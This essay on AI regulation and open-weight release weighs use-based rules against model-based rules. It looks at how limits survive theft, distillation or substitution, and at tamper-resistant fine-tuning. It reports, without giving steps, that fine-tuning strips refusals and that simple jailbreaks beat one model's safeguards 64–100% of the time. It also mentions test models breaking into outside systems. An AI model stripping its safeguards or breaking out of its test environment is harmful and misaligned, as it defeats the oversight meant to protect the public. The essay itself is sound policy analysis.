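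Rules about uses can be tailored to the facts that make a use harmful. For example, they can require a bank to explain why it refused a loan, without placing any burden on someone who uses the same model to plan dinner. They also apply when a company switches to another model. But they leave the work of compliance to the businesses closest to the use, many of which are small and know little about how the model works. If a thousand companies build products on one flawed model, each has to discover the flaw, even though the developer might be able to fix it once for all of them.

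Rules about uses also do little against people who intend to break the law. The law already bans making biological weapons, and someone who ignores that ban will ignore a rule against using AI to make them. The model's developer is easier to find and has more to lose. Some harms happen before anyone has chosen a use, as when models being tested broke into outside systems in 2026. These gaps are the main reason to regulate at least the most capable models directly, as Bengio urged in Canada.

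Deciding which models to cover is difficult. The AI Act presumes that a model may pose systemic risks, and gives its developer extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This is easy to check before release, but the number of calculations does not directly measure how dangerous a model is. A very large model may have no unusual ability to cause harm, and a smaller one trained on a stronger model's answers may be just as capable at a particular harmful task.

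Rules about uses suit hiring tools, because employers are easy to identify and applicants can complain. Rules about models are better suited to preventing help with cyberattacks, because the developer is easier to identify than the anonymous user.

### Purpose limitation for trained models

Another proposal would attach the permitted use to the model itself. It is based on purpose limitation, a principle of EU data protection law. An organization that collects personal data must state a specific purpose and may not later use the data in ways incompatible with that purpose, with some exceptions, such as for research. A hospital that records patients' voices to study depression cannot simply sell the recordings to an insurance company.

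The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier argue that this protection can disappear once somebody trains a model on the data. Suppose the hospital uses the recordings to train a model that detects depression from a person's voice. If the model contains no personal data, data protection law may not stop the hospital from selling it. An employer could then use it to screen out job applicants with depression, even though the patients gave their data to help treat people like them.

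One proposal would require anyone who trains a model to define its purpose in advance, and later users to keep to that purpose. The restriction would cover training the model, supplying it to others and using it. It would do more than ordinary data protection law to protect applicants who never gave anyone their data. It would differ from Article 25 of the EU AI Act, which lets a company change a system's purpose as long as it accepts the duties that follow.

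Current law partly closes the gap. The EU's data protection authorities said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so data protection law may still apply to the model if people can extract the data. The employer would also need its own legal basis for processing each applicant's voice. But applicants are unlikely to object if they don't know that the employer is using the model.

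The proposal works best for models like the hospital's, which have a single function that can be stated in a sentence. It is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model. Its developer could state the purpose as "any lawful task," and the rule would then restrict almost nothing. Regulators could reject this, as they do when companies state vague purposes for collecting data, but developers would then have to list the permitted tasks before training a model whose abilities they can't fully predict. If developers could add purposes later with approval, regulators would have to judge each new use of a product with millions of users.

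## What happens to a limit when a model is copied or replaced

An intruder whom a provider turns away can look for a copy of the restricted model or a different model that does the same job. Four events can make such a model available, and each affects the provider's limits differently.

### Release, theft, distillation and substitution

In an *official release*, the developer publishes the model's weights. It chooses when to publish, so it can first test the model, leave out parts it considers dangerous and attach a license. Anyone can then download the same weights, and the developer can't recall them.

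*Theft* also gives other people the weights, but the thief chooses when to take them and gets whatever is on the provider's computers, possibly including versions with fewer safeguards. If the copy stays with one criminal group or intelligence service, the public gets none of the benefits of an open release, and defenders may not know that anyone else has the model.

*Distillation* copies behavior rather than weights. Someone sends one model (the teacher) many requests, collects its answers, and trains another model (the student) to give similar ones. For each request *x* and answer *y*, training typically adjusts the student's weights to reduce

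loss = −[log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + log *p*(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) + …]

Here *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the successive tokens of the teacher's answer, and *p* is the probability the student assigns to each. The loss is small when the student would probably have written the same answer. The student learns only what the answers contain. If the teacher refuses every question about viruses, the student learns no virology from the teacher, although it may still pick up general skills such as programming.

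In *substitution*, nobody has to copy anything. The intruder switches to another model of similar ability, which its developer may have trained independently.

A company might distill a hosted model and publish the new model's weights, which an intruder could then use as a substitute for the original. The original developer can guard its own weights against theft and watch for accounts that seem to be collecting answers for distillation, but it has no comparable way to stop a rival from training an equally good model.

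### Which limits survive

The table shows what happens to each of the five kinds of limit.

| Where the limit sits | Official release | Theft | Distillation | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the model has learned | Survives until someone teaches the missing subject | Same, unless the thief also gets the removed parts | The student may know the subject from its own training | Depends on the other model |
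| What training has taught it to answer | Copied, but removable | Copied, but removable | Copied only if the student's training includes refusals | Depends on the other model |
| Tools, filters and permissions | Lost on copies that others run | Lost on the stolen copy | Restrict what the student can learn, but not what it does later | Lost, unless the same operator runs both models |
| Who may reach it | Lost | Lost for the thief | Can slow the copying, but does not control the student | Still works, but no longer matters |
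| Rules backed by penalties | The license binds those who accept it, and laws still apply | The thief has accepted no license, but laws still apply | The provider's terms bind the account holder, and laws still apply | The other provider's terms and the law apply |

Missing knowledge is the most durable limit on a copied model, although the relearning tests described earlier gave widely different estimates of how much text an attacker needs to restore the knowledge. The limit is weaker against distillation, because the student model has usually already been trained on a large and perhaps unfiltered collection of text.

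When someone copies a model's weights, the filters, monitoring and account checks stay with the provider. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, describes these controls as permanently lost once a developer releases the weights. The developer can no longer ban a user, repair a weak safeguard on every copy or withdraw the model.

Permissions are an exception because they stay in place when the operator replaces the model. If an employer switches its agent to another company's model, an account that could only read customer records still can't change them. But an intruder who switches models sets up the new agent's tools and accounts, so no such limit carries over.

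The law still applies after any of the four events, since breaking into a hospital's computers is a crime whichever model the intruder used. But if the model runs on the intruder's own computer, investigators lose a source of evidence, because no provider has a record of the requests.

### Making safeguards resist alteration

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can change them, so researchers have tried to build safeguards that are hard to remove. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), *tamper-resistant fine-tuning* is meant to make the effort of removal closer to that of full retraining than to that of a few steps of fine-tuning.

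One early approach, from about 2023 and 2024, rehearses the attack during training:

1. The algorithm makes a temporary copy of the model and fine-tunes it on forbidden material, as an attacker would.
2. It measures how well the altered copy performs forbidden tasks.
3. It changes the original model's weights so that the same attack would work less well.
4. It also trains the original on ordinary text, so that the model stays useful.

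In simplified form, the algorithm minimizes

total loss = (loss on ordinary text) + λ × (average forbidden ability after a simulated attack)

where λ sets how much ordinary performance the developer will give up for resistance. If this works, fine-tuning from the resulting weights makes slow progress on the forbidden subject. Another early method pushes the model's activations for harmful text toward random noise at many layers, which should leave an attacker's training less to build on.

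During training, a developer can practically simulate only some attacks, usually short ones, and a real attacker can choose others. A defense that holds against the simulated attacks may therefore work only against those. Researchers have repeatedly used further training to remove safeguards that developers had added after pretraining.

In 2025, researchers focused more on pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, trained models on filtered data, and these models resisted much longer fine-tuning than earlier defenses had.

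*TamperBench* (2026) reports that earlier papers' results were hard to compare because their attacks, assumptions and measures differed so much. To make results easier to compare, it tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including ordinary versions and versions with added defenses.

Even if a safeguard withstood all fine-tuning, a model could still look up what it does not know. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unsolved problem. Human experts are better than novices at searching the web for answers in their field, so a model that never learned virology might also make poor use of virology papers. The paper reports no known direct test of this in large models. No safeguard yet both prevents such lookups and resists tampering.

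Some researchers hope to guarantee a model's limits mathematically, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that nobody has demonstrated this on a leading model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which argues for a middle path between open and closed release, calls model-level safeguards early-stage and technically demanding. A developer that publishes weights today should assume that some users will remove the model's refusals.

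Attackers may not need to alter the model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, as reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in the result. But AISI also found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of an earlier version, GLM-5.2, and of DeepSeek V4-Pro. The nonprofit SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive security or dual-use biology tasks it set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

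### How soon a substitute arrives

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In December, Raschka put the gap on general tests at 93 days (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026).

Both estimates compare an open-weight model's score with when closed models reached a similar one. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) places GLM-5.3, which scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Raschka used an index of general ability, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first publicly available closed model to reach that level.

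The subject tested explains part of the difference, since an open model can nearly match closed models in mathematics but be further behind in hacking. In May, Epoch AI reported an average gap of four months on its general index, which is shorter than its cybersecurity figure. But an open model can also lag less in cybersecurity than it does overall. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged GLM-5.2, a June model, to be similar overall to a closed model from December 2025, but similar in cybersecurity to one from February 2026.

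The date of the count matters just as much, because the measured gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka's figure was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it reached 93 only because 29 more days had passed. Epoch's estimate likewise ran to October, although Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August. The same scores would give a gap of about four or five months if the count ended at that release. Epoch's estimate also came before Kimi's weights were public.

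The measured gap also depends on which tests and closed models are used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions, deliberately or not, which would make their models look better on those tests. Raschka counted only closed models that the public could use, and noted that laboratories might have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of Epoch's cybersecurity scores are based on only a few tests.

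AISI estimated in July that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months on short security tasks and by up to seven on long simulated attacks. It cautioned that this did not show whether open-weight models would match the large jump that closed models had made in the spring, but they did so within months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated December 8, reports that the two models performed similarly on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic released Mythos 5, its less restricted model, in June and offered it only to selected organizations. Kimi's weights came out five months later, so anyone can now download a rough equivalent.

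A substitute model can be cheap to run. AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### What a delay is worth

A gap of a few months helps if defenders can use it to prepare. Suppose a new hosted model can find 1,200 flaws in important software. Its provider gives only defenders access, and six months later an open-weight model is released that can find the same flaws. If the defenders need four months to repair everything, they finish two months before attackers get the open-weight model. If they need twelve and work at a steady pace, 600 flaws remain when it is released, and attackers have six months to exploit those not yet repaired. The restriction has then shortened the exposure from twelve months to six.

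Counting flaw-months shows how much even an incomplete head start can help. One flaw-month is one unrepaired flaw that attackers can find for one month. The table assumes that defenders start at once and work at a steady rate, and that attackers can't find the flaws without such a model.

| Time needed for repairs | No restriction | Substitute after three months | Substitute after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
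| Four months | 2,400 | 150 | 0 |
| Twelve months | 7,200 | 4,050 | 1,800 |

If repairs take twelve months and the substitute arrives after six, exposure falls by three quarters, because half the flaws are already fixed and attackers have less time to exploit the rest. If the substitute arrives after three months, exposure falls by less than half.

These figures favor the restriction because they are based on every defender having access from the first day. Suppose instead that a quarter of the flaws are in software whose maintainers don't qualify for access and start work only when the open-weight model comes out. Even if they finish within four months, their 300 flaws add 600 flaw-months that the restriction did not prevent. Giving more defenders early access can therefore be as useful as a longer delay.

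Publishing a repair can help attackers until users install it, because the fix can show where the flaw was. A plan that ends when the fix is written would not cover this risk. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 worked backward from fixes that Firefox's maker had published but not yet delivered to users. It produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

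Project Glasswing is a real example of such a head start. Anthropic gave selected defenders Claude Mythos Preview in April, and by late September Fasano and colleagues judged that models with similar abilities had reached the public. To judge what the head start achieved, we would need to know how many flaws the partners repaired in that time, not just how many they found.

Defenders may also be slower than attackers to adopt AI. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made this argument in September. By then, software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, and nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

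In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that powerful hacking abilities could no longer be kept among well-meaning users. This seems right as a prediction about permanent control, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is evidence for it. But a restriction can still be useful, since in the example a six-month delay prevents most of the exposure even when defenders are slow.

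### Attackers with open models and resold access

By November the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, concerns software that directs AI agents through an attack. Developers originally made this software for authorized security testing. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to the software's wide availability, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers."

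The open models are substitutes. Resold access is different from all four events because the model stays on its provider's computers and somebody sells the use of an account. The provider's filters still apply, and the provider can close the account if it notices the resale. Account checks like those described earlier should make such accounts harder to get. Attackers' use of resellers suggests that hosted models still offer them something, whether greater ability, convenience or a low price. The reporting doesn't include how many attacks used each source.

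The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run, but they were noisy and so easy to detect. Tighter limits on the most capable hosted models would probably have prevented few of these attacks, because attackers could carry them out with models already available. Such limits matter more for abilities that those models still lack.

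The rise began soon after the release of GLM-5.3 in August. The timing fits substitution, but the agency did not single out any model, and attackers were also adopting new tools. The evidence shows which routes attackers use more clearly than it shows what any particular release caused.

### Whether to release the weights

Restricting access to a model's weights also harms people who would never attack anyone. They can't run the model privately on their own computers or adapt it to their needs. Some safety research also requires the weights, including work by AISI's Model Transparency team. Outsiders can repeat one another's experiments on a downloaded model because it will not change, and they can check a developer's statements about it without the developer's permission.

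Open release also spreads power. A few companies that control the best models can decide which businesses get them, what users may ask and when a product ends. A government can also put pressure on those companies. In June, a directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models, but someone with a downloaded model could have kept working. This protection is incomplete, because the largest models need expensive computers and few organizations can afford to train their own. However, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the leading ones within a year.

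The case for restriction rests on release being irreversible. A developer that is unsure how dangerous its model is has a reason to wait, because it can still release the model later.

The danger a release adds depends on what people can already download. The first open-weight model that can build complex cyberattacks changes what an intruder can do, while the fifth may add almost nothing except lower prices. Developers can abuse this reasoning by each releasing a model slightly more capable than the last and calling the difference small. Added danger is still a better test than whether a model is open, because it distinguishes a model for translating rare languages from one that leads in hacking.

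Some supporters of open models have been reconsidering the cyber risks. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the risks had started to materialize, though he saw the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working.

A developer can also release a hosted model first and publish its weights later. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. A longer interval would give defenders more time to use the hosted model before the developer loses control over copies. It would also give the developer more time to see what people do with the model. If a competitor publishes an equivalent in the meantime, the developer will have lost customers, and defenders will have gained only the time until that release.
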